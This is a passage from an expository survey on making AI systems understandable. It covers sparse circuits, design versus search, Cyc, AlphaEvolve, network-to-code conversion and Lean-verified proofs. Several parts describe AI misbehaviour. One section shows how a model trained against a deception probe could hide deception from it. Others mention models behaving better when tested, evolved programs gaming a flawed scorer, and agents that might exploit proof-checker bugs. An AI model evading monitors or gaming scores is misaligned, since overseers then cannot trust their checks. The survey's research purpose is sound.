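A second circuit gave stronger evidence, because the researchers used it to predict mistakes they had not yet seen. The model has to close a list with one bracket, or with two if the list is inside another list. It estimates the nesting depth by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the previous tokens, then checks whether the average is above a threshold. In ten tokens, one open bracket gives an average of 0.1 and two give 0.2, so a threshold of 0.15 would separate them. But in 40 tokens, two open brackets average only 0.05, which is below that threshold. The researchers therefore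 expected the model to fail on long nested lists, and the unpruned model did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

### What it costs

At the same training loss, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary (dense) model. If the total number of weights stays fixed, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but the model worse. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed makes the circuits smaller and the model better.

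The main drawback is compute. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Graphics chips are fast because they multiply matrices in solid blocks, so scattered zeros save little work. Better software could close part of the gap, but Gao and colleagues argue that even specialised chips couldn't close all of it.

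Size is the other obstacle. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still describes going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights as a challenge, and Qwen3.6-27B has roughly a thousand times that many. Circuits also become less clear for harder tasks. The researchers fully worked through only three circuits, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. In the post announcing the paper, leogao writes that the hope is to build a fully readable model at about the level of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and to learn general lessons from it, but that anyone is unlikely to train the most capable models this way.

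### Can pruning invent a circuit?

In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the experiment with models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits, although the advantage was weaker on one of three tasks. But some of the circuits seemed to be artifacts of the pruning.

In one task, the model had to continue a sentence with "he" or "she" to match a name. Drori made the task nonsensical by changing the right answers to "is" for men's names and "when" for women's. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate, compared with about ten nodes for the real task. The model had never learned the nonsense task, so pruning must have built that circuit from parts that do other things.

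Another test used sentences in which one person urges another, and the model has to choose "him" or "her" to refer to the first person named. Drori pruned using only sentences with one man and one woman, which a circuit can get right by choosing the pronoun that doesn't fit the second name. On sentences with two men or two women, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, but many of the pruned circuits gave it almost none, so they had solved the first set by a different method than the full model.

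Drori blames the pruning method, not sparse training. He set removed nodes to zero, whereas OpenAI set them to their averages, and he suspects that using averages might have given more faithful but larger circuits. The evidence for the bracket circuit is stronger because its predictions held for the unpruned model. One commenter recommended making pruning more faithful by removing combinations of the unneeded nodes, chosen at random or to cause damage, as adversarial parameter decomposition does.

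### Describing one weight at a time

A circuit explains what a weight does in one task, but the same weight may do something else in other text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tried to describe what single weights do across all of a model's training text. They set one weight to zero, found the tokens where the predictions changed most, and had a language model write short rules for when the weight matters.

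To test a rule, they switched the weight on only where the rule applied, and then only where it didn't. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0004. If switching it on where the rule applies reverses 90% of that rise, and switching it on everywhere else reverses 10%, the rule scores 0.9. A rule had to score at least 0.75 and apply to no more than half of all tokens. One weight in OpenAI's model, for instance, mattered at the words "import" and "from", which load other code in Python.

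The table gives the share of nonzero weights that passed. The last column counts only weights whose rules held reliably on ten new samples of text.

| Model | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia 70M (dense) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Sparse training helps, but even in the best model 85% of the nonzero weights have no reliable rule. The rules could refer only to nearby tokens, so some of those weights may have a purpose that the rules couldn't express. Even a reliable rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it computes. In dense models, neurons or pieces of the weights may be better units to study than single weights, so the low figures for those models don't show that people can't decode them.

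### Limiting how many neurons are active

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) limited how many neurons could be active at once and left the weights unrestricted. Its five-layer model of children's stories has 8,192 neurons in each feed-forward layer, but only the eight most active can contribute at each token. A language model described a sample of neurons, then used the descriptions to tell text that activated a neuron from text that didn't. It was right 86.6% of the time for the sparse model's neurons and 60.5% for those of a dense model with the same loss, where guessing would score 50%. A dense model with as many neurons as the sparse one reached only 66.7%, so the limit on activity accounted for most of the improvement.

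Limiting the number of active neurons may not require a much larger model. Reducing it from 64 to eight required layers about 2.3 times as wide to keep the same loss. It is unknown whether this holds for models that do more than write children's stories. The design also does not make attention easier to read.

Such a model is also useful for testing decoding tools, because researchers know exactly which eight vectors each layer has added. Korznikov and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder and a transcoder on one layer. The average cosine similarity between a neuron's true output vector and the closest vector found was 0.47 for the autoencoder and 0.71 for the transcoder, where 1 is a perfect match. They also trained a dense layer to imitate the sparse one, and found that each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the original neurons.

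### Linking a sparse model to a dense one

Because sparse models require so much compute, they would be more useful if they could explain existing dense models. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) lists this as one of two ways forward, along with more efficient training.

Gao and colleagues trained a small sparse model alongside a dense one, with bridges that translate activations between the two at every layer. They trained the models so that a computation could start in one, cross a bridge and finish in the other with nearly the same output. They then took a sentence that opened with a double quotation mark, changed the "quote type" channel in the sparse model to its value for a single mark, and carried the change over to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the quotation with a single mark. A similar edit, for whether a line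 of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Both models had only four layers, and the researchers call the results preliminary.

The factoring method in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* avoids training a second model. When the researchers applied it to every attention and feed-forward matrix in GPT-2 small, the loss was 3.90. Further training of the nonzero weights lowered the loss to 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a model with as many nonzero weights that was trained to be sparse from the start. This further training used less than 1% as much text as training the sparse model did, not counting the text used to train GPT-2 itself. But it optimizes for predicting text well, so the resulting model may no longer compute its predictions the way GPT-2 does. In the much larger Qwen3.5-27B, the researchers replaced only one matrix.

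### Using readouts as a training signal

The methods above fix the form of the network in advance. Interpretability tools could also guide what the network learns, if a tool that people use to inspect finished networks became part of the training objective. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, raised this idea in response to Alex Flint's case for designing AI systems instead of searching for them.

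Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposes a version of this called intentional design. If the training text contains correct arithmetic written in the style of a pirate, ordinary training teaches the model both the arithmetic and the style. Goodfire used a sparse autoencoder to break the proposed update to the model into labelled parts, including one for pirate speech. In principle, a person or another model could then keep the arithmetic and reject the rest. Deleting the pirate direction from each update doesn't work, because the model learns another way to represent the style. Goodfire reports that other algorithms work for fairly simple behaviours.

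The usual objection is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to become less reliable once it is used as a target. Suppose a probe for deception measures activations along the direction (0.6, 0.8). An activation of (3, 4) scores 5, so training penalises it. The model could stop deceiving people, or it could represent the same deception as (4, −3), which scores 0. Either change would lower the score, so training on the score alone doesn't ensure that the model stops deceiving people. Weight sparsity is safer here because a weight of zero has no effect whatever the model learns, whereas a probe's score is only an estimate of the property it is meant to detect.

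Goodfire accepts that naive methods fail in this way, so it runs the probe on a frozen copy of the model. In an experiment on reducing made-up statements, the probe's readings of the frozen copy provided the reward for training the model. The model can't improve its score just by rearranging its own activations, since the probe doesn't read them, but it could still learn to write text that misleads the probe. Goodfire reports that the method reduced made-up statements over billions of tokens of training, and that the probe still worked on the trained model. This is encouraging, but people can check factual statements against other sources. They have no such check for hidden goals, where a misleading probe would do the most harm.

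Training against a tool also makes it less useful for auditing, because developers can no longer treat its readings as independent evidence about the result. Goodfire suggests using tools that need little compute, such as sparse autoencoders, in training and keeping slower ones, such as activation oracles, for the final test. It describes this as hypothetical and concedes that tools which share an assumption may miss the same things. Researchers could test this with an auditing game, in which they plant a goal in a model, train the model against one tool until that tool no longer detects the goal, and check whether the others still do.

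## Explicit design compared with search

With sparse training, concept bottlenecks and probe-based rewards, an optimiser still builds the network. People could instead build AI from parts they understand, as they do with bridges and databases. In 2020, the AI safety researcher Alex Flint made a detailed case for this approach, which Flint called design. Flint contrasted it with search methods such as training, in which engineers choose how to score candidates and an optimiser adjusts them until one scores well.

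### Flint's argument

*Search versus design* (Flint, 2020) describes design as a loop of construction and factorization. Construction puts materials together until something works. Factorization reorganises the result into parts that each have a simple and accurate description. Flint kept a diary while writing a small program to set up projects on Google's cloud service. The program had to check repeatedly whether a new project was ready, and give up after a time limit. Flint moved that code into its own function, and from then on had to remember only that the function waits for the project and reports success or failure.

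On this account, a whole system is comprehensible if its parts are comprehensible and joining them takes only a little extra machinery. A car meets this definition because it divides into parts such as an engine and a transmission, and the engine divides into smaller parts. The argument against search then has five steps.

1. Search constructs and scores candidates but never factorizes them, because the score doesn't depend on whether anyone can describe the parts.
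2. Most artifacts that do a given job are unwieldy, meaning that no description of them is both simple and accurate. Most valid Python programs, for instance, are a tangle.
3. Search therefore yields unwieldy artifacts, unless something in the score favours readable ones.
4. People can't check an unwieldy artifact part by part, so they can only test it from outside.
5. Outside tests are enough for simple artifacts, but not for sophisticated ones on which lives depend.

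Flint gives the example of a program for sorting whole numbers where a single mistake would be fatal. An engineer could train a neural network on millions of lists, or write a sorting algorithm. One such algorithm, insertion sort, takes the numbers one at a time and puts each in its place among those already sorted. Given 3, 1, 2, the sorted part is (3), then (1, 3), then (1, 2, 3). A single number is already in order, and each step keeps the sorted part in order, so the result is correct for a list of any length.

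Tests can't give that assurance about the network. There are 100¹⁰ possible lists of ten numbers from 0 to 99, and checking a million of them per second would take about three million years. If the network passes a million random tests, the engineer can be 95% confident only that it fails on fewer than about three in a million lists drawn the same way.

Flint admits that sorting is an easy case for design because people already know how to do it, but the contrast does appear in practice. A programmer can find the second largest number in a list with a few lines of code that always work. The Alignment Research Center's 432-weight network for that task is sometimes wrong, and the center's researchers could roughly describe only some of the network's neurons.

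### Does training tangle everything?

Training is not a random draw from all the networks that would work, but the move from step 2 to step 3 treats it almost as one. One commenter on Flint's essay pointed out that living things are modular at many scales, even though evolution is also a search. Modularity can help a search by letting it change one part without disrupting the others.

Later evidence mostly supports the commenter. Trained networks reuse directions and features for several purposes, and the 2026 neuron studies found that most neurons had one main use. So training doesn't avoid modular structure, and step 3 is too strong.

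Flint replied that a reader needs both modules and descriptions of what the modules do. Biologists can see that a tree has parts, but they have spent centuries working out what those parts are for. This point has held up better. Even a perfect label for every neuron would describe only the lowest level of the system, and processing a single token can require hundreds of thousands of neurons in a large model. Programmers can work with that many lines of code because the code is organized into functions, files and libraries. Nobody has found a comparable hierarchy covering a whole language model.

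Design doesn't guarantee readability either. Another commenter imagined sending a pile of smartphones to Isaac Newton, who would learn little from them. Flint answered that Newton would also need the documentation and all the background knowledge it assumes. Documentation can also mislead. In Flint's work, a cloud service returned an error code that normally signals a permissions problem, so Flint spent some time changing the login code. The call had actually failed because the project didn't exist yet. Flint discovered this by trying the call on projects that did and didn't exist, which was easy because the faulty description concerned one small part of the system.

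Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, suggested in the comments that a designed artifact works because of the reasoning behind it, while one found by search works because of the evaluation used to select it. By this test, training a network together with an explanation of itself is still search, and the explanation may score well without being true. Flint agreed. The problem has since appeared in natural language autoencoders, whose descriptions contain invented details.

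### Does trust need understanding?

People often trust things that nobody understands. Aspirin was sold for about seventy years before anyone explained how it relieves pain, and blind people rely on guide dogs without knowing how the dogs' brains work. One of Flint's critics would choose a sorting network that had passed several million tests over a human sorter, as long as the inputs stayed similar to those in the tests. The critic also said that engineers should avoid building systems in which one wrong output would be a catastrophe.

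These examples count against step 5 as a general rule, but they depend on conditions that advanced AI may not meet. An aspirin trial is informative about later patients because the drug acts the same way whether or not anyone is studying it. Language models can recognise a test and may behave better because of it. People have thousands of years of experience with dogs, and one bad dog can do only limited harm. Flint's argument is therefore most convincing for systems that can tell a test from real use and could do great damage. Even for these systems, understanding would supplement testing rather than replace it. Flint notes that American regulators approve an aircraft based on both flight tests and the manufacturer's account of each subsystem.

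### How much can people design?

A system can also combine design and search. In the comments on Flint's *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* (2020), a reader called Vaniver gave the example of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi. Training produced the network that judges positions, but people programmed the rules of the game and the procedure for looking ahead through possible moves. A successor, MuZero, had to learn its own model of the game. Vaniver argued that Go programs with no trained parts do far worse than those with them, whereas MuZero does only somewhat better than AlphaZero. If designing the higher levels reduces performance that little, the loss might be worth accepting.

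A second commenter objected that this makes nearly everything a hybrid. For example, OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, learned through a training algorithm that people had designed. Someone replied, accepting this and naming biological evolution as the only known case of search with no design at any level. The second commenter had already hinted at a better answer, which is to ask whether the designed part still runs in the finished system. AlphaZero's look-ahead runs at every move, so a person can read part of how it plays, whereas the algorithm that trained OpenAI Five does nothing once training ends.

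Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar distinction in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describing modern AI as grown rather than crafted. Engineers understand the procedure that adjusts the weights, much as parents understand how to have a child, but they don't understand how the weights produce the behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that developers can't rely on an AI having the goals they intend. "Grown" correctly describes where the weights come from, but the addition circuits show that people can sometimes read the weights after training.

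It is also unclear what the crafted alternative would be. In *Inscrutability was always inevitable, right?*, Byrnes (2025) poses a dilemma for Yudkowsky. If programmers write facts such as "tires are usually black" into the source code, it becomes so long and full of exceptions (some tires aren't black, and muddy ones don't look it) that nobody can follow it. If they don't, the code must define a learning algorithm that finds such facts by itself. That algorithm may be short and clear, but a short, clear algorithm also produced GPT-3, which is inscrutable. A commenter raised the same difficulty with Flint in 2020, suggesting that a beautifully designed AI might stop being readable once it had read a book. Flint accepted that a good design would probably use search internally, but wanted people to design at least the basic architecture.

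Wyeth (2025), in *Glass box learners want to be black box*, supports Byrnes's side with a theorem that Shane Legg proved in 2006. For any program that predicts the next digit in a string of 0s and 1s, we can build a string that it gets wrong at every digit by running the program at each step and writing down the opposite of its guess. If it guesses 0, 1, 1, the string begins 1, 0, 0. This string is hardly more complicated than the program, since the program plus one extra instruction generates it. A predictor that can learn every string up to some level of complexity must therefore be about that complex itself. Wyeth expects that a short algorithm for intelligence exists and that it will turn into something that looks like noise as it learns.

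The theorem covers every possible string, including ones built to defeat the predictor, and the real world may be easier to predict. A complex system can also be legible, like an encyclopedia, where people can read any page. Some of Byrnes's readers therefore hoped for a learning algorithm that stores each concept in a known format, even if there are a billion concepts. Others would settle for readable goals attached to opaque knowledge, but a goal such as protecting people has to refer to the system's opaque knowledge of people. In *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, 1a3orn (2023) doubts that any more readable replacement for trained matrices is available.

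### Expert systems and Cyc

For several decades, many AI researchers tried to write knowledge into their systems by hand. In the 1970s a team at Stanford built MYCIN, which used several hundred if-then rules to recommend antibiotics. In one evaluation, specialists rated 65% of its treatment plans acceptable, compared with 42.5–62.5% for five members of the medical faculty. MYCIN never entered routine use. The computer maker DEC had more commercial success with XCON, which chose the parts for customers' orders. By 1986 XCON had processed about 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy. Such systems worked in narrow fields with stable vocabularies, but they became hard to maintain as the rules multiplied.

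Douglas Lenat thought that expert systems failed outside their specialities because they lacked common sense, and he started Cyc in 1984 to supply it. Cyc's staff wrote down, for example, that people have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter but half a table isn't a table (Lenat, 1995).

Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, show how Cyc reasons. Suppose someone sees their daughter take her first step, and the question is whether that person is smiling. The available rules include these:

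- A person's daughter is one of their children.
- People love their children.
- Taking one's first step is a significant accomplishment.
- Learning that someone you love has accomplished something significant makes you happy.
- When something makes you happy, you smile.

The program assumes that the person isn't smiling and combines statements two at a time. The first two rules give "people love their daughters", and combining this with the description of the scene gives "this person loves this girl". After about six more steps the program reaches a contradiction, so it concludes that the person is smiling. It can print the whole chain in stilted English, with the source of every rule.

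The steps Cyc prints explain its answer much better than any readout from a neural network, because they are the computation. But the rules hold only by default, so a step can be wrong. If each step is right 99% of the time, and errors are independent, a chain of 100 steps is right only 37% of the time. Lenat and Marcus report that Cyc often produces chains of that length.

Speed was a worse problem. Cyc's language can express statements about what one government wants another to believe, and no known general method reasons quickly in a language that expressive. The staff added specialised reasoners, such as one that balances chemical equations, and their number grew from 20 in 1989 to more than 1,100 by 2023. Lenat disclosed in a footnote that the team had quietly switched off the general reasoner about ten years earlier, after it timed out on more than a million queries in a row.

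Cyc did find customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 years worth of knowledge finally goes to work* (2016) describes one version that let doctors search for patients in ordinary English and another that flagged a possible case of insider dealing. The second version used an organisational chart showing that two people had once sat next to each other, and a rule that people who sit together know each other.

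Lenat originally predicted that Cyc, once it knew enough, would learn by reading and run its own experiments, according to the summary of Yuxi Liu's history in *Obituary for Cyc* (2025). The staff's output suggests that Cyc never learned much this way. In 1995 *CYC* reported about a million handwritten rules from 100 person-years of work, or 10,000 per person-year. Liu, in *Cyc*, gives final totals of 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million, or 15,000 rules per person-year. If Cyc had begun to teach itself, that rate should have risen far more in the following decades. Liu finds no evidence that Cyc reached general intelligence.

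Cyc's defenders point out that the project was hardly a fair trial of the idea. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that other researchers may have ignored the approach because the company kept the system closed. Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, argues that machines still need to represent and reason about common sense, even if they do it without Cyc. Neither point shows that people can write enough common-sense knowledge by hand.

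### Vision, chess and driving

Hand-built vision programs lost their lead more abruptly. Until 2012, the best programs for naming objects in photographs used features that people had designed. One popular feature, SIFT, divides a small patch of the picture into 16 squares and records the strength of edges in eight directions in each, giving 128 numbers. Engineers trained only the last step, which turned such numbers into a label. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, which had 1,000 categories, the best program of this kind left the right label out of its top five guesses for 26.2% of the pictures. AlexNet, a neural network that also learned its features, did so for 15.3%. Its first layer had learned to detect edges in various directions, so search had produced some of the same kinds of features that engineers had designed.

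Explicit design lasted longer in chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined up to 200 million future positions per second. It scored positions with about 8,000 features, mostly chosen and weighted by hand. Stockfish, the leading chess program of the 2010s, worked similarly, scoring positions by adding up terms that a programmer could read, such as a bonus for a rook on an open file.

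Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions in 2020. The early networks learned from scores that Stockfish had computed with its handwritten evaluation. The developers announced that in a match against the previous version, the new one would typically win at least ten times as many pairs of games as it lost. In 2024 they removed the handwritten evaluation. The look-ahead is still handwritten, so Stockfish now resembles AlphaZero in that people can read its look-ahead procedure but not how it judges positions.

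In 2020, Flint cited self-driving cars as an example of a field that still relied mostly on design. Tesla announced in its 2024 release notes that a single trained network for city driving had replaced more than 300,000 lines of handwritten code.

### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, drew a general rule from this kind of history in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. When researchers build their own knowledge of a problem into a program, it helps at first, but then progress levels off. A more general method overtakes the program by using more computing power, which keeps getting cheaper. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and vision.

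Sutton names two methods that make good use of computing power, learning and search, where "search" means looking ahead through possibilities as Deep Blue did. A look-ahead algorithm is itself explicitly designed, and it is short and readable. So Sutton objects to handwritten knowledge of chess or vision, but his lesson still allows handwritten procedures. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in the same year that people had merely moved their ingenuity elsewhere. For example, the networks that won in vision apply the same small detector everywhere in a picture because their designers knew that a cat can appear anywhere in it and still be a cat.

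Brooks's reply leaves a role for designers but doesn't make the trained weights easier to read. Flint's answer, which accepts Sutton's explanation, is more useful. Search improves with computing power because machines do it, while design has moved at the speed of human thought, so the record compares automated search with manual design and gives little indication of how well automated design would do. Flint wants researchers to automate design, and considers factorization the least understood part of it. Christiano agrees that AI designers could narrow the gap, but says it is completely unclear whether they would beat search. He thought design was being "badly outperformed" in AI in 2020, with no competitive designs to imitate, so he preferred to prepare for a future in which search wins.

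The lesson also concerns only performance. A society could choose a weaker system because people can check it, as it does when it requires slower aircraft that are better understood. That choice gets harder as the gap in ability grows, and for language the gap is very large.

### What a designed rival would have to supply

To match a current language model, a designed system would first need comparable knowledge, and nobody knows how many rules that would take. At Cyc's rate, writing a billion rules would take about 67,000 person-years and cost $6.7 billion, which the largest AI companies could afford. But money may not be the main obstacle, because Cyc's managers found that larger teams usually got less done in total. Each new rule has to fit with the others, and the number of possible conflicts grows faster than the number of rules.

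Much of the knowledge may also be hard to write down. Lenat and Marcus concede that even English may not be able to express what a cat looks like. A commenter on Flint's essay gave the example of turning a picture of a horse into one of a zebra, which trained networks can do. Good programmers who had heard a lecture on the problem but had no pictures to work from would probably fail, because the task requires more detail about horses and zebras than anyone can keep in mind.

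An explicitly designed system would also have to use its knowledge. It would have to interpret ambiguous sentences by weighing many weak clues in a fraction of a second, which Cyc's general reasoner failed to do. It would have to learn a new word or rule from one conversation. It would need skills as well as facts, such as writing a working program from a vague request. A designer would have to understand each of these abilities well enough to build it, whereas a language model acquires them all through one training procedure.

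A compact theory of intelligence might make the task smaller. Azerbayev (2022) uses the term "legibility hypothesis" for the claim that people could work out the algorithm for general intelligence contained in the human genome. The genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, so the algorithm can't be longer than that. But a newborn knows very little, so the algorithm would give designers a learner, and they would still have to decode what it later learned. Nobody has yet shown how to explicitly design either the learner or its knowledge at the level of a current language model.

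## Searching for readable programs and checking without reading

Explicit design is slow because people have to do the work. But an optimiser can also produce results that people can read if it searches through computer programs instead of weights. When nobody can read the result, a proof that a computer can check may be enough.

### Searching over programs

In 2023 Google DeepMind's FunSearch paired a language model that proposed short pieces of code with a program that scored them. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, works on the same principle. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a five-step loop.

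1. A person supplies a working program, however crude, marks the parts that may change, and writes a scoring function.
2. The system picks an earlier program from its database and puts it in a prompt, along with a few others and their scores.
3. A language model proposes a change to the code.
4. The system runs the new program and scores it.
5. It stores the program in the database, which favours high scores but keeps some variety, and returns to step 2.

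FunSearch evolved a single function of up to 20 lines and needed millions of proposals, while AlphaEvolve can evolve hundreds of lines and needs only thousands.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 grids of numbers. The school method takes 64 multiplications, and a method from 1969 takes 49. AlphaEvolve's takes 48, and it also works on larger grids, block by block. Anyone can check the method by working through the algebra. But the code AlphaEvolve evolved was a program that searches for such methods, using random noise and many adjustable settings, and reading it doesn't explain why 48 multiplications are enough. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) also used AlphaEvolve mainly to evolve search programs.

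A rule for Google's data centres is much easier to understand. When a job arrives, the scheduling software has to choose a machine for it. Let c be the share of a machine's free processors that the job would take, and m the share of its free memory. AlphaEvolve's rule picks the machine with the highest score:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. Machine A has 4 processors and 16 gigabytes free, so c and m are both 0.5 and the score is −3. Machine B has 20 processors and 10 gigabytes free, so c is 0.1, m is 0.8 and the score is about −9. The rule picks A. On B, the job would leave 18 processors free but only 2 gigabytes of memory, too little for most jobs to use those processors. The last two terms penalise this kind of imbalance, and the first two favour machines with more room.

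Novikov and colleagues report that the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. Google chose it over a neural network trained by reinforcement learning because it performed better and because engineers could read it, debug it and predict its behavior. The rule also can't do much harm, since it only ranks machines that the scheduler has already confirmed can run the job.

Both results depended on a score that a computer could calculate, and Novikov and colleagues say that tasks requiring manual experiments are out of scope. A flawed score can also mislead the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), which examines how people use AlphaEvolve, describes programs that raised their scores without solving the problem, for example by returning a type of data that the scoring function did not handle correctly.

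### Turning a network into code

When nobody can supply a useful starting program, researchers could train a neural network on the task and then convert it into code. Michaud, Liao and colleagues automated this in *Opening the AI black box* (2024) for small recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and carry a vector, the hidden state, from each step to the next. Their system, MIPS, has four stages.

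1. Train networks of different sizes, and keep the smallest that gets every test answer right.
2. Rewrite the weights in a simpler form that gives the same outputs, and round any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.
3. Record the hidden states and look for clusters that could stand for bits or whole numbers.
4. Find the shortest formula for how those bits or numbers change at each step, and write it as Python code.

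For example, suppose the hidden states take the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps between them are all multiples of 1.5, so the states are 1.5k + 0.2 for k = 1, 2, 4 and 5. MIPS then works with k.

In a network that added binary numbers, the hidden states formed four clusters, which MIPS decoded as two bits: the output digit and the carry. A short rule can update both bits. If s is the sum of the two new digits and the old carry, the output is 1 when s is odd, and the new carry is 1 when s is at least 2.

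MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, where success meant a program that was always right. GPT-4 Turbo, which tried to write programs from example inputs and outputs, solved 30. Together they solved 43, so MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo didn't. But MIPS failed on nearly half of the tasks, even though they were all small algorithms and the researchers had left out any that their networks didn't learn perfectly.

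MIPS also slows down sharply as the hidden state holds more bits, because it tries every way of matching clusters to strings of bits. There are 24 ways with two bits and about 21 trillion with four.

Later systems extend the idea to transformers. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, train a transformer whose internal choices become discrete during training, which makes it easier to convert into a program. Their method did about as well as MIPS on the discrete tasks tried by both, and it handled tasks with continuous values. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) converts transformers trained on algorithmic tasks into RASP, a programming language made for describing transformers, then measures how often the program and the original give the same answer.

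In ordinary language models, researchers have replaced only some of the parts with programs. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, showed Claude Sonnet 4 what an attention head attends to in a sample of children's stories, and asked for a Python program that predicts this from the text alone. They did this for all 1,664 heads in four models, for about $150 in total. They then ran three of the models with programs replacing the quarter of the attention patterns that the programs matched best. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by as little as 16%.

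That is an increase in loss of about 0.15, which may mean the model is substantially less capable. The replaced heads were also the easiest to replace. Many heads in GPT-2 attend mainly to the first token, and in TinyLlama, removing the first quarter of the heads did no more damage than replacing them with programs. The programs determine only where a head attends. The original weights still determine what it copies, and the feed-forward layers are unchanged.

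### Compiling code into a network

Tracr, which David Lindner and colleagues introduced in 2023, does the reverse. It takes a program written in RASP, a language for describing what transformers compute, and produces the weights of a transformer that runs it. Because the researcher wrote the program, they know what each part of the network does and can use the network to test decoding tools.

Suppose the program calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. The compiled transformer needs a direction for "this token is x", a head that averages it over the earlier positions, and another direction for the result. A decoding tool should find those two directions and the connection between them. If it reports something else, the researcher can tell that it is wrong, which is rarely possible with a trained network.

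Compiled networks are tidier than trained ones, so a tool that passes this test may still fail on a real model. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) give a recent example in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, which follows up an MIT finding that GPT-6 Astra can write the weights of a small network directly, without running any code. Astra's networks for a simple version of the game Breakout scored 514, 550 and 307 in three attempts. One network from the earlier MIT work had only 815 nonzero weights out of 20,486.

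Goworek and colleagues separately asked Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra to translate one of Astra's Breakout networks into Python without running it. Both programs matched the network's move in all 49,189 positions tested. The programs showed that the network predicts where the ball will land, moves the paddle there and ignores the bricks.

But when Astra read three networks that the researchers trained in the ordinary way on new games, it worked out where things were on the board but mostly missed how the games worked, such as what each action did. Recovering a compiled program from a network is therefore much easier than decoding what training produced.

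### Trusting a proof that nobody has read

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that it consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which both theorems and proofs are code. There was no paper for people to read, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows logically from earlier ones.

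Nobody had to read those lines to trust the result. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day on four grounds:

- Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Lean's standard mathematics library.
- Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was exactly the library's statement.
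- Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Proof checkers can have bugs too, so they also need to be checked. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models had found a series of bugs in Lean's kernel earlier that year, and that some people worried an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner therefore built a checker that comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof. This checker was among those that accepted the Riemann proof.

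Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version about 76,000 lines long. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that this version proves the same theorems, relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, and passed six checkers.

The checks establish that the hypothesis is true but don't explain why. Rubinstein has been writing a guide for human readers with the help of AI models. Its second draft is 265 pages long and still relies on thirteen unproved statements, some taken from the Lean code.

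All this works because the theorem is short and exact. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard shows in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that a small slip in a statement can change its meaning. Fermat's Last Theorem holds that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive integers when n is at least 3. If it is written in Lean for all natural numbers, it is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Someone would soon notice this slip, since nobody could prove the statement. A slip that made the statement too weak would be worse, because a proof of it would still pass every check.

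Longer statements make such slips more likely. The computer-checked classification of finite simple groups needs about 5,600 lines of definitions just to state the theorem, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. Of 290 papers that OpenAI released with Lean code, about 38 came with code that didn't state the paper's main theorem, although OpenAI had never said that it did.

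### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want proofs like these for the behaviour of AI systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, sets out an approach with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

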